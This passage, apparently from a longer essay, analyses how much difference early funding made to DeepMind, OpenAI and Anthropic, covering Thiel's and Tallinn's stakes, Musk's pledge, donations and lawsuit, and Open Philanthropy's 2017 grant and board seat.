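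Calling it Thiel's money is also a simplification. According to Summify's automated summary of Mallaby's book, Thiel's partner at Founders Fund, Luke Nosek, was the real enthusiast for DeepMind, while Thiel was more hands-off. If this is right, DeepMind had two supporters at the firm, and Nosek might have kept arguing for the investment if Thiel had been unsure, though he would still have needed his partners' agreement.

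### Who invested later

By early 2014, DeepMind had raised more than $50 million, according to tianpan.co. Thiel's first payment was less than 5% of that. *Google DeepMind*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the company, lists the other main investors as Musk, the entrepreneur Scott Banister, and Horizons Ventures, which invests the private fortune of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. It also calls Tallinn an early investor and adviser.

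The British company register shows who owned DeepMind when Google bought it. The first six rows of this table use the share counts that Pulse took from the register, and Tallinn's row uses his own estimate of his stake.

| Shareholder, January 2014 | Shares | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
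| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 13,126 | 0.1% |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | about 164,000 | about 1% |
| Everyone else | about 6.2 million | about 38% |
| Total | 16,406,358 | 100% |

The last group must include Horizons Ventures, and probably includes Banister and some of the staff. The founders may also have held options (rights to buy more shares later), which would not appear in the table.

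Tallinn's part in DeepMind was smaller than many accounts suggest. An undated Business Insider profile of Hassabis names only Musk and Tallinn as examples of his early investors. Calling Tallinn an "early investor" is defensible, because his fund invested before Google bought the company, but many readers will take it to mean that he helped start DeepMind. By his own account, he joined only after the first round. He ended up with about a third as many shares as Musk.

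This correction matters because Tallinn was the clearest example of a safety-motivated funder among DeepMind's investors. Most of the first money came from Thiel, who had funded people worried about AGI but seems to have invested in DeepMind out of excitement and hope of profit. If Tallinn had paid for the first year instead, DeepMind would be a simple case of somebody who feared AGI creating a company to build it. People who feared AGI did help the founders reach Thiel, whom they met through Yudkowsky and his institute's conference.

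### Whether someone else would have paid

Tallinn is the most obvious alternative to Thiel. He was already rich from Skype, took AGI seriously, and later invested in DeepMind, so he might have paid for the first round if Thiel had refused. But buying about 1% of a company that has a well-known lead investor is much easier than buying half of one that has nothing. Tallinn also feared what AGI could do, so he might have been less willing to help start a new lab than to gain some influence over an existing one.

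Musk and Banister are weaker alternatives because they came from the same circle as Thiel. Thiel, Nosek and Musk co-founded PayPal, and Banister was an early board member. If Thiel had turned down the pitch, his friends would probably have heard about it and might have been put off, so it would be a mistake to count each later investor as a separate chance of replacing him. Without the PayPal circle and the people around the Summit, Horizons Ventures is the only large investor left in the accounts.

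Solina Chau, the founder of Horizons, was more interested in the science than in products, and when DeepMind first offered her $2.5 million worth of shares in a later round, she wanted more. But she only met Hassabis in 2012, after DeepMind had spent two years hiring researchers, largely with money from Founders Fund and the investors who followed it. Without Thiel, she would have met three founders with only a plan. Even if she had still invested, DeepMind would have received its first large sum about two years later than it did.

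British angels could have invested sooner, though probably less. Hassabis told Fortune that American venture capital firms have opened London offices since DeepMind showed that ambitious technology companies could succeed outside Silicon Valley, which suggests that such money was harder to find there in 2010. He had raised money for Elixir in London, but Elixir was making a game that people could buy, and some investors would have remembered that it closed. If each employee cost £70,000 a year, Thiel's £1.4 million would have paid for ten people for two years. A combined £300,000 from a few angels would have paid for four people for about a year before the founders had to raise more.

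They could also have presented DeepMind as another games company and done their research on the side. Investors would have understood this more easily, and the founders knew how to make games. But Hassabis had already tried something similar with Elixir. He had meant AI research to drive the company, but the game took up five years of everyone's time.

A research group at UCL was probably the most realistic way to do the work without an investor. Legg and Hassabis were already there, and a university doesn't expect a profit. But academic grants normally pay for a few people working on a specific project, and a committee of sceptical AI researchers would have had to approve an application to build AGI. DeepMind had about fifty researchers by 2013, and two junior academics probably couldn't have built a group that large in three years. Suleyman, who had no scientific training, would have had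 no obvious place in a university group.

Even after DeepMind had built up its team, it struggled to raise what it wanted when Founders Fund declined to lead another round. If money was still that hard to find for a company with dozens of good researchers, it was probably harder for three people with an idea.

Mallaby's claim that there was no other capital available is close to the truth but probably a little too strong, because nobody seems to have asked Tallinn or Chau to pay for the first round, or to have tried every rich person at the Summit. As a rough guess, there was a one in four chance that somebody else would have paid a similar sum within a year. The founders were persistent and would probably have found some money eventually. If Thiel had refused, DeepMind would most likely have started a year or two later, or spent those years as a group of four or five people. Either way,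 his money was decisive, even though the lab might well have existed without him.

A two-year delay would also have postponed DeepMind's work and used up about half of the four or five years in which Hassabis expected to have the field to himself. In 2012 Hinton's group in Toronto showed that neural networks could recognise objects in photographs far better than earlier methods, and large technology companies started to take notice. If DeepMind had started hiring then, its founders would have interested investors more easily but would have had to compete with Google for researchers.

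## A large pledge and smaller payments: Musk and OpenAI

By 2015 the founders of a new AGI lab could find rich people who already believed AI could work, but they had to convince researchers to turn down Facebook and Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. A large pledge could help them recruit, because it suggested that the lab would still exist in five years. OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges but received only about 13% of that in donations over the next five years. Musk proposed the $1 billion figure and also gave more than anyone else in the first two years, so crediting him with the lab's existence leaves open whether the pledge or the cash made the difference.

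### How $100 million became $1 billion

Altman emailed Musk about money in October 2015. According to techyes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, he suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked whether Musk could donate another $30 million over five years. That account may be slightly wrong, because OpenAI (2024) gives $100 million as the total that Altman and Brockman planned to raise. Altman also hoped to have Bill Gates "locked down next week". He doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would give anything, since Facebook had its own AI lab.

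Musk thought $100 million was too little. In an email that Fortune (2024) quotes, he wrote that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." So Musk chose the figure for how it would compare with the competition, not from an estimate of the lab's costs. He was particularly worried about DeepMind, and wrote in February 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to his legal complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted.

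The December announcement named nine donors but did not give the amount each had promised. Some later reports treat the whole sum as Musk's. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI announced that Musk had committed to donating as much as $1 billion eventually. Musk was publicly one of several donors, but he had privately promised to cover whatever the others did not give. Keeping that promise would have required him to pay the full $1 billion only if nobody else had paid anything.

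A guarantee like this makes other people's donations less useful. If Musk would make up any shortfall, $10 million from Hoffman would save Musk $10 million and leave OpenAI no richer. Anyone who knew about the guarantee had a reason not to give. People who only read the announcement may also have assumed that a lab with $1 billion didn't need their money. It isn't clear that any donor reasoned this way, but a smaller pledge would have made it easier to ask for more.

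OpenAI probably had no way to make Musk pay. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit, he acknowledged that no contract set the terms of his donations (Bloomberg, *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI*, 2026). He was answering questions about what OpenAI had promised him, but the lack of a contract would also have left him free to stop giving.

### What OpenAI received

OpenAI's tax filings, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects, show contributions of $133.2 million from 2016 to 2020. OpenAI (2025) gave the same total in a court motion. The filings show $130.5 million through the end of 2019, which confirms the second-hand figure of $130 million.

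Musk's part is harder to divide by year. The best source is FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in which the judge set out the facts neither side disputed. Musk gave about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter for part of 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for the rent on OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020. Subtracting the rent leaves about $25 million, which equals five quarterly payments. That fits the testimony, reported by Courthouse News, of Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money. He said the quarterly payments lasted about a year.

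According to the same ruling, just under $10 million of the rent came after Musk left the board in February 2018, which leaves about $3 million for the months before. The estimates in the table spread each sum evenly over its months and assume that OpenAI counted the rent as a contribution.

| Year | All contributions | Musk (estimate) | Musk's share (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | $47.0 million | $28 million | 60% |
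| 2018 | $49.9 million | $3.5 million | 7% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $4 million | 12% |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $2.7 million | nearly all |
| Total | $133.2 million | $38 million | 29% |

In 2020, the last year of his payments, Musk was still paying OpenAI's rent. By then OpenAI was raising its money through its commercial arm, and he may have been almost the only person still donating to the non-profit.

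The table combines 2016 and 2017 because Musk's money didn't always reach OpenAI in the year he gave it. According to HackerNoon's copy of the complaint, he donated over $15 million in 2016, but OpenAI recorded only $13.8 million from all its donors that year. Musk gave at first to YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, which accepted tax-deductible gifts for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own charitable status. Cause IQ lists a grant of $16.03 million from YC.org to OpenAI in 2017. A good part of that was probably Musk's money from the year before, though it looks like a gift from Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Altman then ran.

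He later gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to one of these funds gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up legal control of the money, but can recommend which charity should receive it. A list of OpenAI's donors may therefore show "Fidelity Charitable" for money that came from Musk.

Pledges also affect which year a gift is counted in. Someone promised OpenAI $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. According to *Schedule O*, an attachment to OpenAI's 2018 tax filing, the gift appears in the tax figures for 2018 but in the financial statements for 2017. If the table followed the financial statements, it would show only about $30 million in contributions for 2018.

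### The other donors

Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million when OpenAI started and later gave employees shares he held in other companies worth "a multiple of that", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Microsoft supplied computing power at a discount in 2016 in exchange for being listed as a sponsor. Open Philanthropy's grant began in 2017.

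The donors other than Musk together gave about $19 million in the first two years. Altman gave $3.75 million of this. If Open Philanthropy's first $10 million arrived in 2017, as planned, everyone else, including Hoffman, Thiel, Livingston, Brockman, Amazon and Infosys, gave only about $5 million. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting in November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk complained that "there are all these names on the website and they haven't contributed", which was only a slight exaggeration.

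Musk also said at that meeting that he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash. His $25 million in quarterly payments was 54% of what OpenAI had recorded by the end of the year. His share would have been 70% if OpenAI had received only about $36 million by early November, which is possible, since other donors were making up for the money he had just stopped giving.

The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* lists OpenAI's major donors in 2018 as Hoffman's foundation, Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, Amazon Web Services, Fidelity Charitable, the video game executive Gabe Newell, and Alameda Research. Alameda was Bankman-Fried's trading firm, so he had given money to OpenAI four years before he invested in Anthropic.

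### Why the figures for Musk differ

In March 2023 Musk tweeted that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI, as Fortune (2023) reported. A year later OpenAI said it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk said in his complaint that he had given more than $44 million. Under cross-examination in April 2026 he put the total at $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg, and said he had also contributed his ideas and reputation.

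No count of Musk's donations comes close to $100 million. It is unclear why some counts put the total at $44 million and others at $38 million, especially since both sides used the higher figure in 2024. According to the complaint, he gave about $35 million in 2016 and 2017, while the court's figures imply about $28 million, so the discrepancy must come from those two years. The lower total is better supported, since the judge treated it as undisputed and Musk accepted it under oath.

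Accounts also differ on when Musk stopped paying. AP reported that he gave the $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, but the court order dates his last payment to 14 September 2020. AP's dates probably cover his quarterly payments but not the rent.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed another in federal court that August. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. A gift to a charity for a specific purpose can create a trust that binds the charity to that purpose. Musk said he had given his money on the condition that OpenAI stay open-source and non-profit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations came with no conditions.

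They also argued that Musk had never given OpenAI any cash, because YC.org and the donor-advised funds had owned the money before OpenAI received it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not accept that this stopped him from suing. He had recommended the gifts, and nobody could name a case in which an intermediary had failed to pass the money on. The intermediaries do not reduce his counterfactual impact either, since OpenAI would not have received this money without him.

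After a three-week trial, the jury deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026 and decided that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the deadline (The Decoder, 2026), so the court never decided what OpenAI had promised Musk in return for his donations, or whether it broke a promise. Even a ruling on those questions would not have shown how much difference the donations made, because a charity can misuse a gift it did not need.

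Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he has. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the judge thought substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and hinted that an appeal would be difficult.

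The trial is still useful for judging the effect of Musk's money, because it produced sworn testimony and private notes from people who had until then argued mostly in blog posts. Both sides had reasons to exaggerate, since Musk wanted to show that the other founders had robbed him and OpenAI wanted to show that he had let down a charity.

### Whether OpenAI would have started without Musk

Musk told the court that without him, OpenAI "would not exist." TechRadar reported that he said he had contributed his reputation and named the company.

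Altman already had a plan for a lab by the time Musk proposed the $1 billion. On 20 November 2015 he described it to Musk as "YC AI", a non-profit with Altman, Musk and Sutskever on its board. OpenAI (2024) published this email and Musk's reply, in which he said the lab should be independent of Y Combinator and would probably work better as an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it. Altman therefore had in mind a legal structure, an organisation to support the lab and at least one excellent researcher. But Musk was already part of the plan, so we can't tell from the email what Altman would have done if Musk had said no.

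The other obvious billionaires were not much help. Altman had more or less ruled out Zuckerberg before he started. Musk said in 2017 that he had "worked hard on gates", but Gates had not visited the office. But Altman knew many investors through Y Combinator, and raising money for AI was much easier in 2015 than it had been for Hassabis in 2010.

In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they believed the non-profit had succeeded "because both you and Sam were in it". They were trying to keep him, so this was probably partly flattery. But they also accused him in the same email of wanting absolute control over AGI, which suggests they weren't only trying to please him.

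Musk's claim is probably too strong. There was perhaps a two in three chance that Altman would have started some kind of AI lab in 2016 without Musk. It would have been smaller and closer to Y Combinator, and it might have had trouble hiring researchers Musk helped recruit.

### Whether the pledge mattered more than the cash

Musk meant the pledge to help OpenAI recruit. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he wrote to Altman on 8 December 2015, in a message that *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces. A Google researcher who joined OpenAI would give up a safe job and access to some of the best computers in the world, and would want to know that the new lab would not close within a year. OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016, and at that rate the pledged $1 billion would have lasted 89 years.

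Good researchers were also OpenAI's greatest need at the beginning. Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that powerful ideas come from top people, and that large computer clusters were well worth having but less important. If he was right, an announcement that helped with hiring may have done more for the lab that winter than another few million dollars.

But OpenAI then had to pay the people it hired. Salaries made up nearly 60% of its spending in 2016, and Sutskever alone received $1.9 million, about a seventh of what the lab raised that year. If no cash had followed the announcement, the new employees would have found out within months.

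The figure also probably didn't need to be so high. A pledge of $100 million would have covered almost nine years of spending at the 2016 rate, which might have been enough to reassure a researcher who trusted Altman and Sutskever. The emails are good evidence of what Musk hoped the larger number would do, but they don't show that anyone joined because of it.

The lab soon stopped relying much on the pledge. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should increase its 600 GPUs, the chips on which it trained its neural networks, to 5,000. He put the cost over the next year at up to $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million for running it, which together was less than 2% of the $1 billion Musk had guaranteed. He also warned that the lab would eventually need large amounts of capital, and called funding "the biggest piece that's outside of our direct control". It would have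 been strange to write that to Musk if either man still expected him to pay the full $1 billion.

More cash wouldn't always have helped, either. In notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, but that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

The pledge probably mattered more than the payments for the few months when OpenAI was hiring its first researchers. After that the payments mattered more, and by mid-2017 the lab's plans depended on how much computing power it could afford.

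### Whether other donors could have paid

OpenAI spent $39.9 million in 2016 and 2017, and donors other than Musk gave it about $19 million. Without him, it would have had to raise about $21 million more or spend roughly half as much. Hoffman and Moskovitz were both billionaires, so either could easily have paid the difference. When Musk withheld his money in late 2017, Hoffman covered salaries and operations, according to OpenAI.

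Other donors' gifts in 2018 are the best evidence that they could replace Musk. They gave about $46 million that year, more than twice their total for the previous two years. One donor had pledged $20 million of that in 2017, but even the remaining $26 million or so was almost as much as the roughly $28 million Musk had given in the first two years.

But the donors of 2018 were backing an organization that already had a respected team and a public success. In August 2017, OpenAI's program had beaten the world's best players at the one-on-one version of Dota, a popular video game. Li Ka-shing's firm Horizons was in the same position when it invested in DeepMind two years after Thiel. Because these funders came in after an early success, their support is weak evidence that they would have provided money before it.

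Even with the new donors, OpenAI raised just under half of the $100 million it had hoped for in 2018. Altman testified that after Musk suspended his payments the lab had "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI's tax filings support this, showing net assets of $7.1 million at the end of 2017, enough for about three months at that year's average rate of spending.

Altman's testimony helps Musk's case here more than his own. AP reported that he told the court Musk had "put the company in a very difficult place", which a donor whom others could replace at once could not have done. But Altman also testified that Musk's departure improved morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

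If Musk had never given anything, the other donors would probably have found some of the missing $21 million in the first two years, perhaps half. OpenAI would then have had about three-quarters of its actual budget, a significant loss but one it could have survived. His money made the early lab noticeably larger. By 2018 others could replace it, though none of them gave close to the amount of the pledge. Microsoft became the first investor to put $1 billion into OpenAI in July 2019, and it received a right to a share of the profits.

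## A grant made for a board seat: Open Philanthropy and OpenAI in 2017

Musk funded OpenAI to get it started and help it catch up with Google, while Open Philanthropy wanted a say in the lab's decisions. OpenAI was already 15 months old when Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant in March 2017, and Open Philanthropy said publicly that it was paying mainly for a partnership. The grant is therefore a good test of how much difference money makes when it is meant to buy influence rather than keep a lab running.

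OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy first, asking about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend as it liked. Under the proposal, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would also join OpenAI's board.

### The published reasoning

Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to a lab that did leading research, employed top researchers and was openly trying to build transformative AI, roughly meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its staff expected such labs to be essential for making safety research respectable and for shaping policy if transformative AI seemed near. They thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Vicarious, an AI start-up, might have qualified, but it published too little for them to tell.

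DeepMind belonged to Google, which didn't need donations. Karnofsky said in December 2017 that a philanthropist often has little to offer a company like Google, according to a transcript from GiveWell (2018), the charity evaluator he co-founded. He described OpenAI as a non-profit that was "otherwise very similar to an industry lab", so it was probably the only leading lab where a grant could buy this kind of access.

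OpenAI had at first stressed that AI should be spread as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had moved closer to this view, and Open Philanthropy no longer saw any clear disagreement. It still expected disagreements in future, and thought the different starting assumptions would make for productive discussion. This argument is a little too accommodating, since both agreement and disagreement count in the grant's favour.

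Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

Open Philanthropy made the grant so large mainly because it thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Its staff also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so they cared less about any particular line of research than about having a relationship that would help them react to events. They were usually reluctant to provide too much of an organisation's budget, but OpenAI had other large donors.

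Karnofsky called this general approach "hits-based giving", in which most grants can fail if a few succeed spectacularly. Open Philanthropy was then giving away $100 million to $200 million a year, not counting its grants to GiveWell's recommended charities, so OpenAI's $10 million was 5% to 10% of that. The grant was a bet that OpenAI would become important, which it has, and that Karnofsky's presence would change what OpenAI did.

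### Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties could have affected Open Philanthropy's judgement. It had relied heavily on its technical advisers in deciding that OpenAI was one of the two leading labs, and some of that advice may have come from OpenAI's own employees. Few people in the field would have disagreed with that conclusion, but it was harder to judge whether OpenAI's leaders shared Open Philanthropy's values and how much good Karnofsky would do on the board. By the end of 2017, at least, he and Tuna had the final say on grants, so he may well have approved the one that gave him a seat. OpenAI didn't pay him for serving on its board, according to its tax filings.

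He also had some of the access that the grant was meant to buy. He lived with two of the lab's researchers, so he could learn a good deal about it and argue with them about safety without the $30 million grant. The board seat added a vote, a formal role in overseeing safety work and regular contact with the rest of the leadership.

### How long the money would have lasted

This table compares one year's instalment with OpenAI's spending, using the tax filings collected by ProPublica.

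| Year | OpenAI's spending | $10 million as a share of it | How long $10 million would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $28.7 million | 35% | 4.2 months |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | 19% | 2.3 months |
| 2019 | $3.3 million (non-profit only) | Not comparable | Not comparable |

The 2019 figure can't be used here because the filing covers only the non-profit, and the lab's work moved to the new commercial arm that year. The lab as a whole almost certainly spent at least as much in 2019 as in 2018. If so, the third instalment would have lasted at most 2.3 months, and the whole grant would have paid for a little under nine months of the lab's work.

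OpenAI had $6.8 million in cash and savings at the end of 2017, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a reproduction of OpenAI's 2018 tax filing. It also owed about $3 million in loans from officers, directors or key employees. If Open Philanthropy's first $10 million hadn't arrived and nothing else had changed, OpenAI would have run out of money in November.

Without the grant, Altman would have known since the spring that the money wasn't coming, and could have asked other donors or hired more slowly. The loans suggest that people close to OpenAI would have helped cover a gap. But the grant mattered more than Open Philanthropy had reason to expect in March. Musk, the largest of the other donors, suspended his quarterly payments within months, and $10 million was 30% of the gifts OpenAI received that year.

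Open Philanthropy may also have paid faster than planned. The $20 million pledge in OpenAI's 2018 filing came from an unnamed donor, but it equals what Open Philanthropy would still have owed after its first instalment. If Open Philanthropy made that pledge, its grant covered 37% of OpenAI's spending over the two years, not 25%. This is only a guess, since another donor could easily have promised the same round sum.

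If the last instalment arrived in 2019, it probably made little difference. Microsoft invested its $1 billion in the commercial arm that year, and the non-profit finished the year with net assets of $30.8 million, slightly more than the entire grant.

### What Moskovitz thought would have happened

Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, has given the best account from someone involved. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he had gone back over messages from around 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%".

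He was right, because OpenAI had started more than a year before the grant. But the critics in the discussion were mostly worried that the grant might have sped up OpenAI's progress. They thought that without it, OpenAI might have had less money or accepted a worse deal from somebody else.

Moskovitz thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its commercial arm. Alternatively, its first donors might have given more. He was "quite skeptical" that the grant had sped up AI, and hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed it down.

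The tax filings only partly support him. At OpenAI's actual rate of spending, the instalments for 2017 and 2018 covered about six and a half months, so a fundraising round half a year earlier seems about right. By late 2018 OpenAI could also have shown investors a robot hand that handled objects with unusual skill and a program that had beaten a team of very strong Dota players. But the first shortage would have come a year before that, in the winter after Musk stopped paying, when OpenAI had no commercial arm for anyone to invest in.

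Moskovitz also argued that OpenAI should have been able to draw on the "up to $1B" its original funders had promised. This is his weakest point, since most of that money never came and Musk was already withholding his share.

One critic inferred from the board seat that OpenAI probably had no better way of raising the money, because giving up a seat is a significant concession that it would otherwise have avoided. Moskovitz replied that young organisations normally give seats to their major backers, and that Altman had treated the grant as a friendly invitation, with "no worries if not". Altman could be relaxed while he still expected Musk to make up any shortfall, but he would probably have been less so by November 2017.

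OpenAI would have had perhaps a nine in ten chance of surviving without the grant. Reid Hoffman was already covering salaries that winter and could have afforded another $10 million. OpenAI would have been less likely to replace the whole sum on time, so it would probably have spent several million dollars less over the following year.

### Paying for draws from an urn

Another commenter thought that even a small loss of money could have mattered, because nobody can predict which experiments in advanced AI will work. If an expensive experiment gives disappointing results, a lab can give up on the idea or change a few settings and try again, and the choice may depend on how much money it has left.

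The commenter compared this to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for an extremely impressive AI model. The chance of at least one winner in n draws is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

so $30 million, which pays for 30 draws, raises the chance of success. How much it does so depends on how many draws the lab could afford anyway, as the commenter acknowledged. The second row of the table uses the roughly $103 million that OpenAI received from other donors between 2016 and 2020, assuming that Open Philanthropy paid its full $30 million.

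| Money from other donors | Chance of a winner without the grant | Chance with the grant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.0% | 26 percentage points |
| $103 million (received) | 64.5% | 73.7% | 9.2 points |
| $1 billion (pledged) | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 points |

If OpenAI had received the whole $1 billion, the grant would have made almost no difference. With the money it did receive, the gain is about nine points, a lot for one donor. The commenter made up the price and the odds to illustrate the argument, so these results show only how much the grant's effect depends on OpenAI's other funding.

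Moskovitz called the urn a bad analogy. He argued that a lab doesn't need a spectacular success to keep going, because it only has to raise enough for the next stage. If the $30 million mattered, OpenAI would have needed to raise another $30 million, at any valuation, when its money ran out, and it could have done that with a much less impressive model than raising $1 billion would require. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, which did nothing but research for most of its life and still raised many rounds, because somebody got excited about its story and it reached smaller milestones.

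Many of the balls in the urn carry small prizes, and each prize pays for more draws. OpenAI's history fits this quite well. Its Dota victory in August 2017 was a small prize, and donors gave it nearly $50 million the next year.

Vicarious supports Moskovitz's point that a lab can survive for years on modest results, but it never produced anything like ChatGPT. The commenter was asking whether more money makes a breakthrough more likely, and it might, because a lab can stay open while running fewer experiments than it would like. The urn also leaves out the possibility that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. If it had raised another $30 million six months later, it would have made the same draws six months late, so the grant would have affected the date of a breakthrough more than the chance of one.

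### Whether the seat was cheap

Some people thought Open Philanthropy had got a bargain, since its $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI had announced. The blogger Ben Hoffman (not Reid Hoffman, the OpenAI donor) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He reasoned that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else in return for the seat, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement.

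By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried less about people who already knew the subject than about someone deciding a year later how to help with AI safety. That person would see that Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI as part of its safety work, hear no criticism from the other safety organisations it funded, and conclude that the experts agreed.

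A commenter writing as Aceso Under Glass objected that OpenAI didn't need anyone's approval, because it had famous founders, full funding and all the researchers it wanted. Another commenter suspected, correctly, that much of the $1 billion wasn't in the bank yet, so $30 million could be a significant part of the available cash. The grant came to about 23% of the gifts OpenAI received between 2016 and 2020.

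Ben Hoffman replied that the grant was a mistake whether or not the money mattered to OpenAI. If $30 million was a lot of money to OpenAI, he argued, then Open Philanthropy was substantially enlarging an organisation that he thought was making AI more dangerous. And if Open Philanthropy wanted to learn about safety research, it could have paid for some of its own.

He left out the possibility that OpenAI wanted the money but could have replaced it. A $30 million gift would have saved Altman months of fundraising, and donors don't expect a share of the profits. OpenAI might gladly have given a board seat in return, even if it would have grown almost as large without the grant. This is close to Moskovitz's view, and it is probably right for most of the three years, though less so for the winter of 2017. It doesn't address the worry about endorsement, since people could take the grant as a recommendation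 regardless of its effect on OpenAI's budget.

### Karnofsky's verdict and the missing review

In *Holden Karnofsky*, a 2023 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about the risk that his grants might do harm and mentioned OpenAI. Karnofsky agreed that, all else being equal, faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He added that the case for the grant was different from the case for OpenAI as a whole, because much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions.

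His overall verdict is unclear. According to the published transcript, he doesn't consider the grant "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". He may have meant that it was neither among the best nor among the worst, or the transcriber may have added the "don't" by mistake, in which case he thought it was one of the better ones. The second reading fits the context better. He had just defended the grant, and he went on, "But certainly we've done a lot of things" that had not worked out, which sounds like a contrast with one that had.

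Karnofsky probably gave this verdict before FTX collapsed in November 2022, because elsewhere in the interview he spoke of Bankman-Fried as a billionaire who wanted to do as much good as possible. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, so the verdict probably also predates the race between AI companies that followed, which is the main thing critics now hold against the grant.

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year and more thoroughly after three years, before any renewal. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and whether the two still agreed about the risks. It might renew the grant if OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for good, or if its own involvement was helping OpenAI become one. Under the second condition, Open Philanthropy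 could have treated problems at OpenAI as a reason to renew.

Open Philanthropy seems never to have published the thorough review. Its write-up of the grant still had no follow-up in April 2024, four years after the three-year grant ended. It may have carried out a review privately. Karnofsky said in December 2017 that Open Philanthropy made predictions about its grants and had started comparing them with the results, but that it often kept its assessments in-house because publishing them could damage its relationships with grantees. A board seat is harder for outsiders to assess than a research grant, which produces papers they can read, because a director's conversations are mostly confidential. Moskovitz was not sure how much he could legally share about Karnofsky's time on the board.

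Open Philanthropy evidently didn't renew the grant on a similar scale, since Musk's rent payments made up nearly all of the non-profit's gifts in 2020. Karnofsky stayed on the board after the money stopped, and OpenAI's filings list him as a director until 2021.

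## Displacing investors who care less: Anthropic's first two rounds

Open Philanthropy paid for influence at OpenAI, which also enlarged the lab's budget. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first round in 2021, thought an investor could do good even if the lab raised no more money than it would have otherwise. He told Semafor that his philosophy was "to displace money that doesn't care". The idea is that if a lab is going to sell the shares anyway, it is better for the buyer to be someone who worries about what the lab might build.

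### How displacement works

A careful investor can displace another investor only if the size of the round is more or less fixed. Suppose a lab wants $100 million and a venture capital firm is ready to provide all of it. A careful investor then offers $30 million. If the founders still sell only $100 million of shares, the firm gets $70 million worth, and the lab has different owners but no more money for computers. If the founders accept both offers in full, the careful investor has displaced nobody and the lab has raised $130 million, 30% more than it would have otherwise.

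Most real investments probably do some of each. The part of an investor's money that displaces other money is

share displaced = (M − O) / F

where F is what the investor pays, O is what the others in the round pay, and M is what the lab would have raised without him. In the example, the share is (100 − 70)/30 = 1 if the founders stick to $100 million, and (100 − 100)/30 = 0 if they take everything.

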